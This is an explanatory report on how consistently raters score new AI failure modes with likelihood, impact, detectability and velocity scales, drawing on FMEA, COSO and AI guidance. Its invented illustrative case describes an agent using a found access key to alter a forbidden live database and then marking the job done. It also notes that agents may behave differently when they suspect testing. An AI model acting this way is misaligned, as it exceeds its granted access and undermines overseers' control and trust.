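# How consistently multi-factor risk ratings work for new kinds of AI failure

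## What a multi-factor risk rating is and what makes it reliable

A risk rating is a score an organisation gives to something that could go wrong, to help it decide which risks to deal with first. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and software companies all produce these ratings, mostly in the same way. A group of people considers one risk at a time and scores it on a few standard factors, such as how likely it is and how bad it would be. Each factor has a short numbered scale, often from 1 to 5. A rule then combines the scores into one overall rating, and the scales and the rule together make up a risk-rating scheme. Companies now use these schemes for AI systems too, including for failures that hardly anyone has seen happen. Two people, or one person on two dates, might not give such a failure the same scores.

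The scores go into a risk register, a list of the significant risks an organisation faces. *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (Hancock, 2015) describes how companies on the advisory board of a risk management programme at North Carolina State University fill in their registers. These companies are probably more interested in risk management than most. A company usually lists its risks first, then picks the factors, defines what each point on each scale means, and collects scores through surveys, interviews or workshops, most often from the top executives and the two levels below them.

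Suppose the managers' scores for "our main supplier goes bankrupt" average 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The most common rule among the companies Hancock covered was to multiply the two, which here gives 8 out of a possible 25, well below the 15 for a data theft (3 times 5). Senior managers then meet to challenge the ranking, as they did in every company Hancock covered, and the finance director mentions that the supplier has been asking for early payment. They raise the likelihood to 4, which brings the product to 16 and makes the supplier's bankruptcy the top risk.

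So a register entry records what some people thought on one day, given what they knew. Averaging their ratings hides how much they disagreed. Hancock noted that averages across participants are often close to 3. An average of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

This hidden disagreement matters more when ratings from different teams are combined. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, recommends using technology risk registers from lower levels of an organisation as input to one enterprise-wide risk profile. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the NIST bulletin that announced the draft, lists "super intelligence" among the fields to bring together, along with cybersecurity and privacy. Comparing a 4 from one team with a 4 from another makes sense only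 if both teams use the scale in the same way.

### Where the method comes from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method from reliability engineering. The US military wrote a procedure for it in 1949, and aerospace firms and later carmakers adopted it. A team goes through a product or process part by part and lists the ways each part can fail, called failure modes. The team scores each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. The detection scale is reversed, so a 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault. Teams traditionally multiply the three scores into a risk priority number, which has arithmetical problems of its own. FMEA developed around hardware and assembly lines, where a team can often look up how many of the last ten thousand parts failed.

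Enterprise risk management is the attempt to handle all of an organisation's risks, from financial to legal to operational, in one process. A widely used framework for it comes from COSO, a private American body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. Writing for COSO, Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, argued that likelihood and impact leave too much out, because unlikely events happen all too often and can happen very fast. They added vulnerability, meaning how prepared the organisation is to anticipate, prevent and withstand the event, and speed of onset, which they also call velocity. They reported that many companies already saw the use of such extra factors. In Hancock's group three years later, velocity and preparedness were the most common factors after the original two. Parkin (2022), in *Risk and control velocity*, a master's research report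 in workplace health and safety, still described time as the missing element in risk management and set out to write definitions of velocity that practitioners could use.

COSO's more recent guidance is less favourable to scoring in general. In *From Guidance to Action*, Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026) draw on a global survey and conversations with risk leaders, and complain that registers and heat maps (coloured grids of likelihood against impact) often take a lot of effort without affecting any choice, which they call "scoring theater". Better agreement between raters would not solve this problem, since people can ignore consistent scores just as easily.

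The scheme with likelihood, impact, detectability and velocity joins pieces of both methods. COSO's vulnerability factor drops out.

| Factor | What the rater has to judge | Name in FMEA | Name in Curtis and Carey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable or frequent the failure is, over a stated period and amount of use | Occurrence | Likelihood |
| Impact | How much harm the failure does if it happens | Severity | Impact |
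| Detectability | How hard the failure is to notice before it does harm (a higher score means harder) | Detection | None |
| Velocity | How quickly harm is felt once the event has occurred | None | Speed of onset |

Because the scheme combines FMEA with COSO-style ratings, evidence about either method covers only part of it. Studies of how well engineers agree on FMEA scores don't cover velocity, and studies of COSO-style ratings don't cover detectability. The factors also overlap. Curtis and Carey acknowledge this for vulnerability, which they say raises both likelihood and impact. Detectability overlaps with impact too, since a failure that nobody notices lasts longer and does more damage. One rater may count that damage under impact while another counts it under detectability.

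Velocity probably has the least settled meaning of the four. The COSO definition, from Curtis and Carey, is the time between the event and the moment the company first feels its effects. Hancock's list defines it as how quickly the event will occur. If a burglar copies a customer file in ten minutes and sells it four months later, a rater could fairly call this very fast under Hancock's definition, but it is slow under COSO's. Two careful raters could therefore agree on the facts and still give ratings near opposite ends of the scale. The COSO definition is better to work with because it has a starting point and an end point, although Curtis and Carey depart from it when they introduce the idea, describing velocity as how quickly the event could happen.

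### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if they are consistent across raters and occasions, and valid if they match the real risk. Suppose five people score the likelihood of a billing error, and all choose 2, which on their scale means about once a year. If the error has actually been happening every week, their ratings are reliable but not valid. If the five had instead chosen 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, at most one of them could have been right, and the score in the risk register would have depended on whom the company asked.

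People can check a rating of a billing error against the logs, but for a failure with no track record there is nothing to check, possibly for years. Until then, they can only measure how closely raters agree. Agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because raters may have had the same training, read the same alarming news story, or deferred to the same senior colleague. In the challenge sessions that Hancock describes, participants hear one another's reasons and can change their minds, so their scores will tend to be closer together afterwards even if nobody brought new information. Measuring how far raters agree independently therefore requires the scores from before the meeting.

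Ratings can be reliable in two ways, and one doesn't guarantee the other. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same item match. Test-retest agreement is how closely the same person's ratings of the same item match on different dates. A cautious lawyer who scores a risk at 5 in March and again in September has excellent test-retest agreement, even if all her colleagues score it at 2 both times. If a whole team instead moves from 2 to 4 over the summer, inter-rater agreement is perfect on both dates but test-retest agreement is poor. The team was still right to change its rating if the system became more dangerous in that time.

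### What makes a failure new

A new failure mode is a way for a system to fail that has few or no recorded cases and no agreed explanation of its causes. NIST says in its guidance on AI risk that failures are difficult to measure, quantitatively or qualitatively, when they are not well defined or adequately understood.

The shortage of cases most directly affects the likelihood score, because there are few or no cases to count. Disputes about causes can make scores differ on every factor at once. One engineer may think that an AI system broke a rule because its instructions were ambiguous, while another thinks that training taught it to finish tasks no matter what. They will expect different numbers of repeats and different worst cases, and they will look for different warning signs.

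AI systems also change between ratings. A developer can train a model further or connect it to new tools without changing its name in the register, whereas a pump of a given make stays much the same from year to year.

Newness is a matter of degree and depends on who is assessing the failure. If a failure is new to one company but familiar to the rest of its industry, the company should use the industry's records before asking anyone to guess at the risk.

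### The factors in current AI guidance

All the main guidance on AI risk includes parts of the four-factor scheme, but not the whole scheme. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses the two oldest factors, defining risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST repeats this definition in its profile for generative AI, which is available in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but these deletions do not affect how risks are scored.

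ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 international guidance on AI risk management, adapts the general standard ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 has a longer list of considerations for analysts, including time-related factors and the effectiveness of existing controls. These are fairly close to velocity and detectability, but ISO 31000 has no scales for them.

The most detailed text is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts prepared and which was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Under that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk that comes with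 the most capable models. They may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix, or a probability distribution.

An appendix to the chapter lists "high velocity" as one of six "contributing characteristics" for signatories to consider when they identify systemic risks. The term means that a risk can materialise rapidly and perhaps outpace mitigations. This is another sense of "velocity", since it compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the response. Signatories identify risks before they score them, so a company can note that a risk is fast and then leave speed out of its estimate. Detectability is not one of the six characteristics, but a separate list of possible sources of risk includes a model's capability to evade human oversight.

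The chapter's glossary entry on internal validity mentions reporting inter-annotator agreement as one way to avoid biased labels in model evaluations, the tests that developers run on a model. The measure on risk estimation doesn't include a similar check. A company could therefore follow that measure exactly and check whether its annotators agree about a chatbot's answers, but never check whether its risk staff agree that the risk is "moderate".

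### An agent outside its scope

An invented case illustrates the difficulties. A company gives routine maintenance jobs on its internal software to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks by itself. The agent may read support tickets, change code in one repository and run tests, but it is not allowed to access the live customer database. It handles 2,000 jobs in its first month. During one job, the tests keep failing because a record in the live database has the wrong format. The agent finds an access key in an old configuration file, uses it to correct the record, and marks the job as finished. An engineer finds the change by chance three days later. No customer has lost anything.

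The company adds "agent acts outside its authorised scope in order to finish a task" to its risk register. The engineer who runs the agent, a security analyst, a product manager, a company lawyer and the risk manager must each score this risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood, impact, detectability and velocity. All five read the same one-page account of the incident and score the risk alone before they discuss it.

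Likelihood looks like the easy one, with one case in 2,000 jobs. But a single case pins down very little. If such events come independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a month, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the $\lambda$ at which one or more cases in a month would have had a 2.5 per cent chance, to the $\lambda$ at which one or none would have had that chance:

$$1-e^{-\lambda}=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda\approx 0.025, \qquad e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda\approx 5.6$$

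At the same workload, then, the record is compatible with anything from one case in more than three years to five or six cases every month. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that nobody updates the model and that the case the engineer found by luck was the only one.

The other factors are no easier to rate. For impact, one rater may score what happened, which was minor, while another scores what the same key would have allowed, including deleting the database. For detectability, raters could count discovery after three days as late, or as in time because no harm had yet followed. For velocity, they could score the change as fast because the agent made it in seconds, or as slow because a wrong customer record might not cause trouble until the next billing run.

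The raters also have to know which situation they are scoring, including whether to assume that the company has already cancelled the old key. Risk managers have the terms "inherent" and "residual" risk for this, but Curtis and Carey report that companies use them in two incompatible ways. Some define inherent risk as the level if the present controls fail. Others define it as the level with those controls working as designed, which the first group would call residual risk. The instruction to the five raters here uses neither term: score the next twelve months, at 2,000 jobs a month, with the controls that were in place on the day of the incident.

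## Writing scales for a failure with no track record

The five raters need anchors before they can score the agent's failure. An anchor is a written description of what a score means, such as "once in 50 years up to once in 100 years" for a likelihood of 2. This example comes from Curtis and Carey, who published five-point anchors for each of COSO's factors as illustrations for companies to adapt. They prefer five points because three spread the risks too little, and with ten, assessors may waste time deciding between a 6 and a 7. They also argue that people interpret more descriptive scales more consistently. That seems plausible, but a long description can still omit the detail on which two raters differ. Raters can often use past cases of a familiar failure to guess what the anchor's author meant, but a new failure mode has few or no past cases.

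### Likelihood

COSO's likelihood scale has two columns, and a company can use either.

| Score | Annual frequency | Probability over the life of the asset or project |
|---|---|---|
| 5, frequent or almost certain | Once in 2 years or more often | 90% or more |
| 4, likely | Once in 2 years to once in 25 years | 65% to 90% |
| 3, possible | Once in 25 years to once in 50 years | 35% to 65% |
| 2, unlikely | Once in 50 years to once in 100 years | 10% to 35% |
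| 1, rare | Once in 100 years or less often | Under 10% |

Take an event that two raters both expect once in 10 years, so that it has a 10% chance of happening in any one year. By annual frequency it rates 4. Over a three-year project, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1-0.9^3=0.271$$

or 27%, which rates 2. The two columns give the same score only if the project lasts between about 10 and 21 years. The raters can therefore hold exactly the same belief and still end up two points apart. Curtis and Carey do tell companies to specify the time period, but both of these raters have done so.

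The frequency column also suits much rarer events than the agent's. One case a month is 12 a year, far above the threshold for a 5. The confidence interval for that single case ran from about one case in three years, which rates a 4, to 67 a year, which rates a 5. The five raters would probably agree quite well on this column because almost every rate they could reasonably believe falls on one of those two neighbouring points, but their agreement wouldn't help the company decide whether to expect the next case this week or in three years.

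For software, raters need a unit of use as well as a period, because an agent that does twice as many jobs has twice as many chances to fail. Some FMEA scales count failures per use. A University of Idaho table compares two published scales. A 5 means one occurrence in 500 events on the first and one in 10,000 on the second. The second scale also has a calendar column. On that scale, the agent's record of one case in 2,000 jobs falls between 5 and 6 by event, but one case a month is a 7.

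Raters also have to choose a comparison class, the set of past cases they use to estimate the rate. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* advises FMEA teams to use the field history of similar items, and says that scores for new designs will always be partly subjective. It is hard to decide which cases are similar. The engineer who runs the agent might use all 2,000 jobs from the first month, which gives a rate of 1 in 2,000. The security analyst might suspect that the agent breaks its rules only when something outside its repository blocks a job, and count only the 40 blocked jobs, which gives a rate of 1 in 40. While the mix of jobs stays the same, both predict one case a month. If the company then assigns harder work and blocked jobs rise to 200 a month, with the total unchanged, the engineer still predicts one case and the analyst predicts five. A single case can't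 show which of them is right about the cause.

Some scales have a worse problem with new failures. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* has four criteria for likelihood. Under one, peer experience, a risk is Low if it has not occurred in higher education, so every failure new to the sector starts at Low, however little anyone knows about it. Under another, current readiness, a risk is High if the university has no effective measures against it, as will often be true of a new failure. Two raters using this table could therefore put the same AI failure at opposite ends of the likelihood scale.

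### What people understand by "likely"

Most scales have a word beside each number, and a busy rater may look only at the word. Psychologists have studied how differently people interpret these words, often using sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

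In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few slightly altered, and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only terms such as "very likely", some could also open a table defining them, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence. Even with the range in the sentence, 41% of the best estimates fell outside what the IPCC had defined, compared with 53% without it. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

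The result also holds in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a larger study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, readers took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words helped again, and also made interpretations more similar across languages.

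The numbers that define a scale's words have to be where people will see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people on sentences from US intelligence reports and measured how far the probability range each reader gave for a word overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with a link to a table of definitions, 40% with a pop-up, and 66% with the range in brackets after the word. About half of the people given the link never clicked it. If a company keeps its anchors in an appendix to its risk policy, many raters probably won't look at them.

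COSO's word for a 3 is "possible", which may be the worst choice available. In earlier studies, some people read it as close to 0% and others as close to 50%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 11 probability words on 19 language models, and "possible" produced the most disagreement there too. The models' average estimate was about 51%, compared with about 37% for people, so if a company lets a model draft its risk register, "possible" could mean something different from what its managers have in mind.

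People most often connect the word "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety authority. The word is therefore a risky label for a failure that hardly anyone has seen. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)".

Vague words probably reduce inter-rater agreement more than test-retest agreement. Budescu and colleagues found that each reader was fairly consistent from one sentence to the next, but readers differed widely from one another. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* draws the same conclusion from several reviews, although some studies dispute how consistent individuals are. If they are consistent, a company could ask each manager to repeat the ratings, get the same scores, and never notice that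 "likely" means 55% to one manager and 85% to another.

None of these experiments involved AI failures, and the participants were mostly members of the public interpreting someone else's sentence, whereas a risk rater chooses a word to express a belief. The findings should still apply to people who later read the risk register. Using numbers doesn't eliminate misunderstanding. In *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of how people understand the side effects of medicines, only between 9% and 50% of participants who received numbers then gave the right figure.

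### Impact

COSO's impact scale covers several kinds of harm: financial loss, media coverage, trouble with regulators, injuries, and staff morale and departures. A score of 5 includes deaths and long-term international media coverage, while a 1 includes brief attention from local media. Each company fills in its own dollar amounts. If different kinds of harm would get different scores, the rater gives the highest.

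This rule stops a rater from averaging a death with a small financial loss. It also makes the score depend on how many kinds of harm the rater thinks of, since considering another kind can raise the score but not lower it. In the agent example, the product manager sees that no customer has lost anything and gives a 1. The lawyer wonders whether the agent's access to customer data was a reportable breach, which would be a 3 on COSO's scale even if the company corrected it at once.

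The rule selects among kinds of harm, but it doesn't settle which course of events to score. Raters are supposed to use the highest consequence "anticipated", and that could mean the worst case, the typical case or the average over all cases. Let 99 out of 100 such incidents cost $2,000 in engineers' time, and let the hundredth delete the customer database at a cost of $20 million. The average is then

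$$0.99\times 2{,}000+0.01\times 20{,}000{,}000\approx 202{,}000$$

dollars. If the company's scale starts with under $10,000 for a 1 and rises tenfold with each point, the typical case rates 1, the average case 3 and the worst case 5. With a familiar failure, past losses would show roughly how often a small incident turns into a large one. With a new failure, the 1 in 100 is itself a guess, and the average depends almost entirely on it. At 1 in 1,000, the average falls to about $22,000, which rates 2.

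Scoring impact by the worst case causes another error if the rater combines it with the likelihood of any incident. If a company has 12 incidents a year and 1 in 100 deletes its database, it would lose the database about once in eight years. A rater who scores likelihood at 5 because incidents happen monthly, and impact at 5 because an incident could delete the database, is rating the company as if it lost the database every month.

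Raters may also differ about whose harm counts. Curtis and Carey define impact as the effect on the enterprise. Their scale includes injuries to customers, but a customer's loss from paying a wrong bill counts only if the company suffers as a result. For AI systems that deal with the public, this definition leaves out much of the harm that outsiders care about.

### Detectability

COSO has no scale for detectability, so the anchors have to come from FMEA. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scale for manufacturing processes, a 10 means no known control can detect the failure, and a 5 means a "moderate likelihood" that current controls will. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* has a similar scale for checks on a design. Most of the steps between the extremes are phrases such as "remote"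 and "very low", which have the same problem as other probability words.

Some detection scales have more concrete anchors. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) ranks failures by the kind of monitoring that would reveal them, with automatic continuous monitoring at 1 to 3 and unplanned offline inspection at 8. *Failure mode effect and criticality analysis of ultrasound device by classification tracking* ranks them by who can notice them and with what tools, giving a 3 or 4 if the operator can simply notice the failure and a 5 or 6 if engineers can mostly find it with professional tools.

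These scales can give different scores for the agent's change to the database. The engineer found it by chance, which corresponds to an 8 on the in-service scale. The security analyst notes that the server log recorded the agent's commands, so any engineer with a search tool could have found them, which suggests a 5 or 6 on the ultrasound scale. The risk manager knows that no check covers this behaviour and gives a 10 on the manufacturing scale. They agree on all the facts, and if the company's anchor is only "hard to detect", they could apply all three views to a single scale.

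Raters also need a deadline, or they can't agree on whether discovery after three days was late.

Tests before release are harder to count as a control for an AI agent than for a pump, which behaves much the same on a test bench as in service. If the company's test environment contains no stray access key, the agent can't do there what it did at work, and 500 clean test runs reveal little. An agent may also act differently if something in its input suggests that it is in a test. More tests of the same kind would then make the raters more confident without making the failure easier to notice. Raters who trust the tests will give a lower score for detectability than raters who doubt them.

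### Velocity

On COSO's scale for speed of onset, a 5 means instantaneous, with little or no warning. A 4 means days to a few weeks, a 3 "a few months", a 2 "several months", and a 1 a year or more. Harm that arrives after six hours has no obvious place on the scale, and few raters could explain how "several months" differs from "a few months". The definition of 5 also combines speed with lack of warning, but fast harm can be forecast. A hurricane, for example, can wreck a town within hours of landfall after days of forecasts.

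The larger disagreement is about when to start measuring velocity. COSO starts when the event occurs. Parkin, in *What has time to do with risk?*, divides velocity into time to cause, time to impact and time to recover. The volcano on Whakaari White Island in New Zealand, whose eruption in 2019 killed 22 people, gets "very slow" for time to cause and "very fast" for time to impact. A rater giving a single velocity score could reasonably choose either end of the scale. Parkin also notes that hardly any research has tested whether velocity is reliable in practice.

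COSO's definition corresponds to time to impact. Time to cause largely repeats the likelihood score, because an event that takes ten years to develop has little chance of happening next year. *Risk velocity the third dimension of risk*, published by Protecht, a company that sells risk software, makes the same point. However, it measures time to impact from the initial cause, which in the agent example might be someone leaving the access key in a configuration file years ago. *The Velocity of Risk* (Ramamoorti, Wanserski and Stover, 2019) defines velocity even more loosely, as "speed or ferocity", which brings in impact. It later associates velocity with the mean time to an event, which is the inverse of frequency.

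Deciding when the interval ends can cause as much trouble as deciding when it starts. Say the agent's change leads to a wrong bill three weeks later, and the customer complains two months after that. A rater who ends the interval at the change gives a 5, one who ends it at the bill gives a 4, and one who ends it at the complaint gives a 3. COSO's wording favours the complaint, because its interval runs until the company first feels the effects. As a result, harm that stays hidden for more than a year would get the lowest velocity score but a high detectability score, and the two would partly cancel out in a combined rating.

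### Where the factors overlap

Raters may count the damage from late discovery under impact, under detectability or under both. A wrong record that costs customers $5,000 a day does $15,000 of damage if found after three days and $300,000 if found after sixty. *Missing Aspects of the Risk* describes a related overlap, treating speed and duration as separate factors while acknowledging that both directly affect impact.

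Detectability also distorts likelihood ratings, because a company can count only the cases it finds. If it finds one case in three, the true rate is three times the recorded rate. A rater who corrects for this will give a higher likelihood than one who uses the recorded rate.

The impact of a failure can change how raters interpret the words on a likelihood scale. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. A rater who pictures a deleted database may therefore take "possible" to mean a higher probability than a rater who pictures one corrected record.

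Some overlap is unavoidable because the factors are connected. Raters handle these connections in different ways, which makes their scores less consistent. A company can reduce these differences by telling raters what to assume about the other factors while they score each one.

### Inherent and residual risk

Raters also need to know which controls to assume are in place. Labeling a risk "inherent" or "residual" is not enough, because companies use these terms in two incompatible ways and COSO's 2004 framework uses them in a third.

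| Who uses the terms this way | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's 2004 framework | Management takes no action at all | Management has responded to the risk |
| Some companies | Present controls fail | Present controls work as designed |
| Other companies | Present controls work as designed | Controls under consideration are in place |

Curtis and Carey accept both company versions. The first helps a company check whether its controls work, and the second helps it choose new ones. Accepting both is reasonable within one department. But if the agent's register entry just says "residual likelihood", one rater will assume the old access key is still active and expect about one case a month, while another will assume the company has cancelled the key and expect hardly any.

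The confusion can arise even within a single paper. Parkin says an accident between a vehicle and a pedestrian at a busy port has a short time to cause, because without controls it would happen within days or weeks. A table in the same paper rates the time to cause for such accidents as "medium slow". Both may well be right if the table assumes the usual controls, but it has no label to show that.

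COSO's 2004 definition of inherent risk is also difficult to apply to an AI agent. A rater can imagine a warehouse without fire controls by taking away the sprinklers. It is much less clear what to take away from the agent, because its developer trained it to follow instructions, and that training may count as a control. If it does, the agent without controls is a different system that nobody in the company has used.

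### Rewritten anchors for the agent

The description of the event should be rewritten first. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before they attach a probability to it, because people who disagree about a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current may disagree about what counts as "large" as well as about the probability. The company's register entry is "agent acts outside its authorised scope in order to finish a task". To apply the words "in order to finish a task", raters have to judge why the agent acted, which is what they dispute. A better entry is "agent reads or changes data that its instructions do not allow it to use". Failed attempts don't count, and each job counts at most once.

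The raters keep their original instruction, which means 24,000 jobs over twelve months with the old key still active, and they also assume the same mix of jobs as in the first month. They then answer one question for each factor:

- **Likelihood:** In how many of the 24,000 jobs would you expect the event?
- **Impact:** What would a typical case cost the company and its customers in total, if the company discovered it one day after the harm began?
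- **Detectability:** What share of cases would the present checks on live jobs report to an engineer within 24 hours?
- **Velocity:** In a typical case, how long after the agent's action would the first harm to anyone occur, whether or not the company noticed?

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Detectability | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $10,000 | 95% or more | 30 days or more, or never |
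| 2 | 0.1 to under 1 | $10,000 to under $100,000 | 70% to under 95% | 7 to under 30 days |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | $100,000 to under $1 million | 30% to under 70% | 1 to under 7 days |
| 4 | 10 to under 100 | $1 million to under $10 million | 5% to under 30% | 1 to under 24 hours |
| 5 | 100 or more | $10 million or more, or a death | Under 5% | Under 1 hour |

A typical case here means the median case by harm. Deletion of the database has its own entry and likelihood in the register. The impact question specifies a fixed time of discovery so that the added harm from late discovery counts only under detectability. The deadline for detection is 24 hours because a deadline of "before harm" would make every fast failure also count as hard to detect. Tests before release and lucky finds don't count as checks.

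For likelihood, each rater also names a comparison class and gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers. One case in 2,000 jobs suggests 12 cases in the coming year, which is a 4. But the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 67 cases, which covers scores from 2 to 4, so a rater could give a 3 without misreading the scale.

These anchors are an illustration, and it would take a trial to find out whether they bring real raters closer together. The likelihood and impact columns would work for most other risks in the register, since they only count dollars and events per year. The detectability column would not, because 24 hours is a long time for an agent that works in seconds but a very short time for detecting embezzlement. The company would need a different deadline for embezzlement, so a 5 for detectability would mean different things in different rows of the register.

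## Combining the factors into one rating

Each of the five raters scored the agent's failure on four factors, but the risk register has space for only one rating. The rule for combining the scores can produce very different ratings from raters who nearly agree, and the same rating from two raters who disagree on every factor.

Combining the scores is a problem because they are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between levels. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would multiply "high risk" by "low severity", yet people readily do so once the words are replaced by a 3 and a 1. Curtis and Carey also warn that the numbers are labels, "not suitable for mathematical manipulation", but add that some companies multiply them to get a preliminary ranking.

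### The usual rules

Companies multiply the scores, add them, take the highest, or look up the combination in a table. The choice of method can change how the risks rank, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but trivial | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Middling | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Rare but disastrous | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

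Multiplying puts the middling risk first, taking the highest score puts it last, and adding produces a three-way tie.

Multiplying would make sense if the scores were proportional to the things they measure, so that a 4 for likelihood meant twice as many cases as a 2. Hardly any scale works like that. Adding makes sense if each point stands for the same ratio, as it does on the likelihood and impact scales written for the agent, where most bands are ten times as high as the one below. For scores of 2 to 4, a likelihood of $L$ means between $10^{L-3}$ and $10^{L-2}$ cases a year, and an impact of $I$ means a typical cost of between $10^{I+2}$ and $10^{I+3}$ dollars. Multiplying cases by cost gives a yearly loss between

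$$10^{L+I-1}\quad\text{and}\quad 10^{L+I+1}$$

dollars. A sum of 6 therefore means $100,000 to $10 million, whether it comes from 2 and 4 or from 3 and 3. The products of those pairs are 8 and 9, a difference with nothing behind it. The reasoning fails for scores of 1 and 5, because their bands have no lower or upper limit.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers score severity, exposure and controllability on scales that Krisper describes as logarithmic, then add the scores. The total determines how strict the development process must be. A total of 10 puts a component in class D, the strictest. Lowering any one score by a point puts it in class C, which according to Krisper halves the development effort.

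Taking the highest score needs no arithmetic, but it assumes that a 5 on one scale matters as much as a 5 on another. That assumption is reasonable within a single factor. AIAG, a North American car industry group, recommends in corrections to its FMEA handbook (2020) that severity be rated separately for the manufacturer's own plant, the customer's plant and the end user, and that the highest of the three be used. The rule works badly across factors, because a harmless event that happens every day would get the top rating.

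The UK MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows each cell of a likelihood-impact matrix to hold a word, a number or a priority category. Whoever draws the matrix can choose the rating for each cell and give impact more weight. Curtis and Carey report that some companies rate an extreme impact with a "possible" likelihood as very high, but a moderate impact with a "frequent" likelihood only as high. This approach uses only the order of the scores and someone's judgment about each cell. If the cells contain the products of the scores, the matrix has the same faults as multiplication.

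### How multiplication enlarges small disagreements

Suppose one rater gives the agent's failure 3, 4, 3 and 4 on the four factors. A more relaxed colleague scores every factor one point lower, and a more worried one scores every factor one point higher. Their products are

$$2\times3\times2\times3=36,\qquad 3\times4\times3\times4=144,\qquad 4\times5\times4\times5=400.$$

No rater is more than one point from the middle rater on any factor, but the highest product is eleven times the lowest. Raising a score from $s$ to $s+1$ multiplies the product by $1+1/s$, and these multipliers compound across factors. Going from 4 to 5 raises the rating by a quarter, while going from 1 to 2 doubles it. This is a problem for new kinds of failure, because raters may well disagree about whether a likelihood deserves a 1 or a 2.

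Still, the elevenfold range overstates the problem if the company uses the products only to rank its risks. There are 625 combinations of four scores. A product of 36 is higher than 238 of them, and a product of 400 is higher than 614. Adding the same scores gives 10, which is higher than 122 combinations, and 18, which is higher than 610. If the register's risks were spread evenly over all the combinations, the relaxed and the worried rater would be further apart in rank under addition, even though their totals are closer together. Multiplication distorts the result when someone treats the products as amounts, such as by averaging them. The average of 36, 144 and 400 is 193, well above the middle rater's 144, so the worried rater has more influence than the relaxed one.

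Multiplying the scores can also hide disagreement between raters. Scores of 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 4, 3 both give 144, although the two raters differ on all four factors. A company that compares only the overall ratings would count this as perfect agreement.

### The case against the risk priority number

FMEA's risk priority number (RPN) is a product of this kind, calculated from three scores from 1 to 10. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a test of FMEA in an English hospital trust, summarises an earlier critique of the RPN by Bowles. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and the highest three are 1,000, 900 and 810. A scheme with four five-point scales has only 55 possible products, and the top two are 625 and 500.

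The gaps do little harm to a team that uses the RPN only for sorting, but they become a problem when a manager reports that a fix has "cut the risk by half". Sorting is all the RPN can do, according to Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues (2024) in *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*.

Duplicate RPNs are harder to justify. Bowles noted that 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure with severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3 with one that has severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 10. Both have an RPN of 240. The factory catches nearly all cases of the first failure, but one that escapes can kill the customer. Most cases of the second reach customers and annoy them slightly. Carmakers' older rules dealt with this by requiring attention to every failure with a severity of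 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

The same disagreement between raters can also change equal RPNs by different amounts. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, ratings of 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection give an RPN of 192, and so do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. If another rater scores severity one point higher, the first RPN rises to 256 and the second to 216.

Practitioners already know about these problems. Perreault and colleagues compared critiques of FMEA from 1991, 2009 and 2013 and found that the critics had independently made largely the same complaints, including that severity ratings were badly defined.

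### Action Priority

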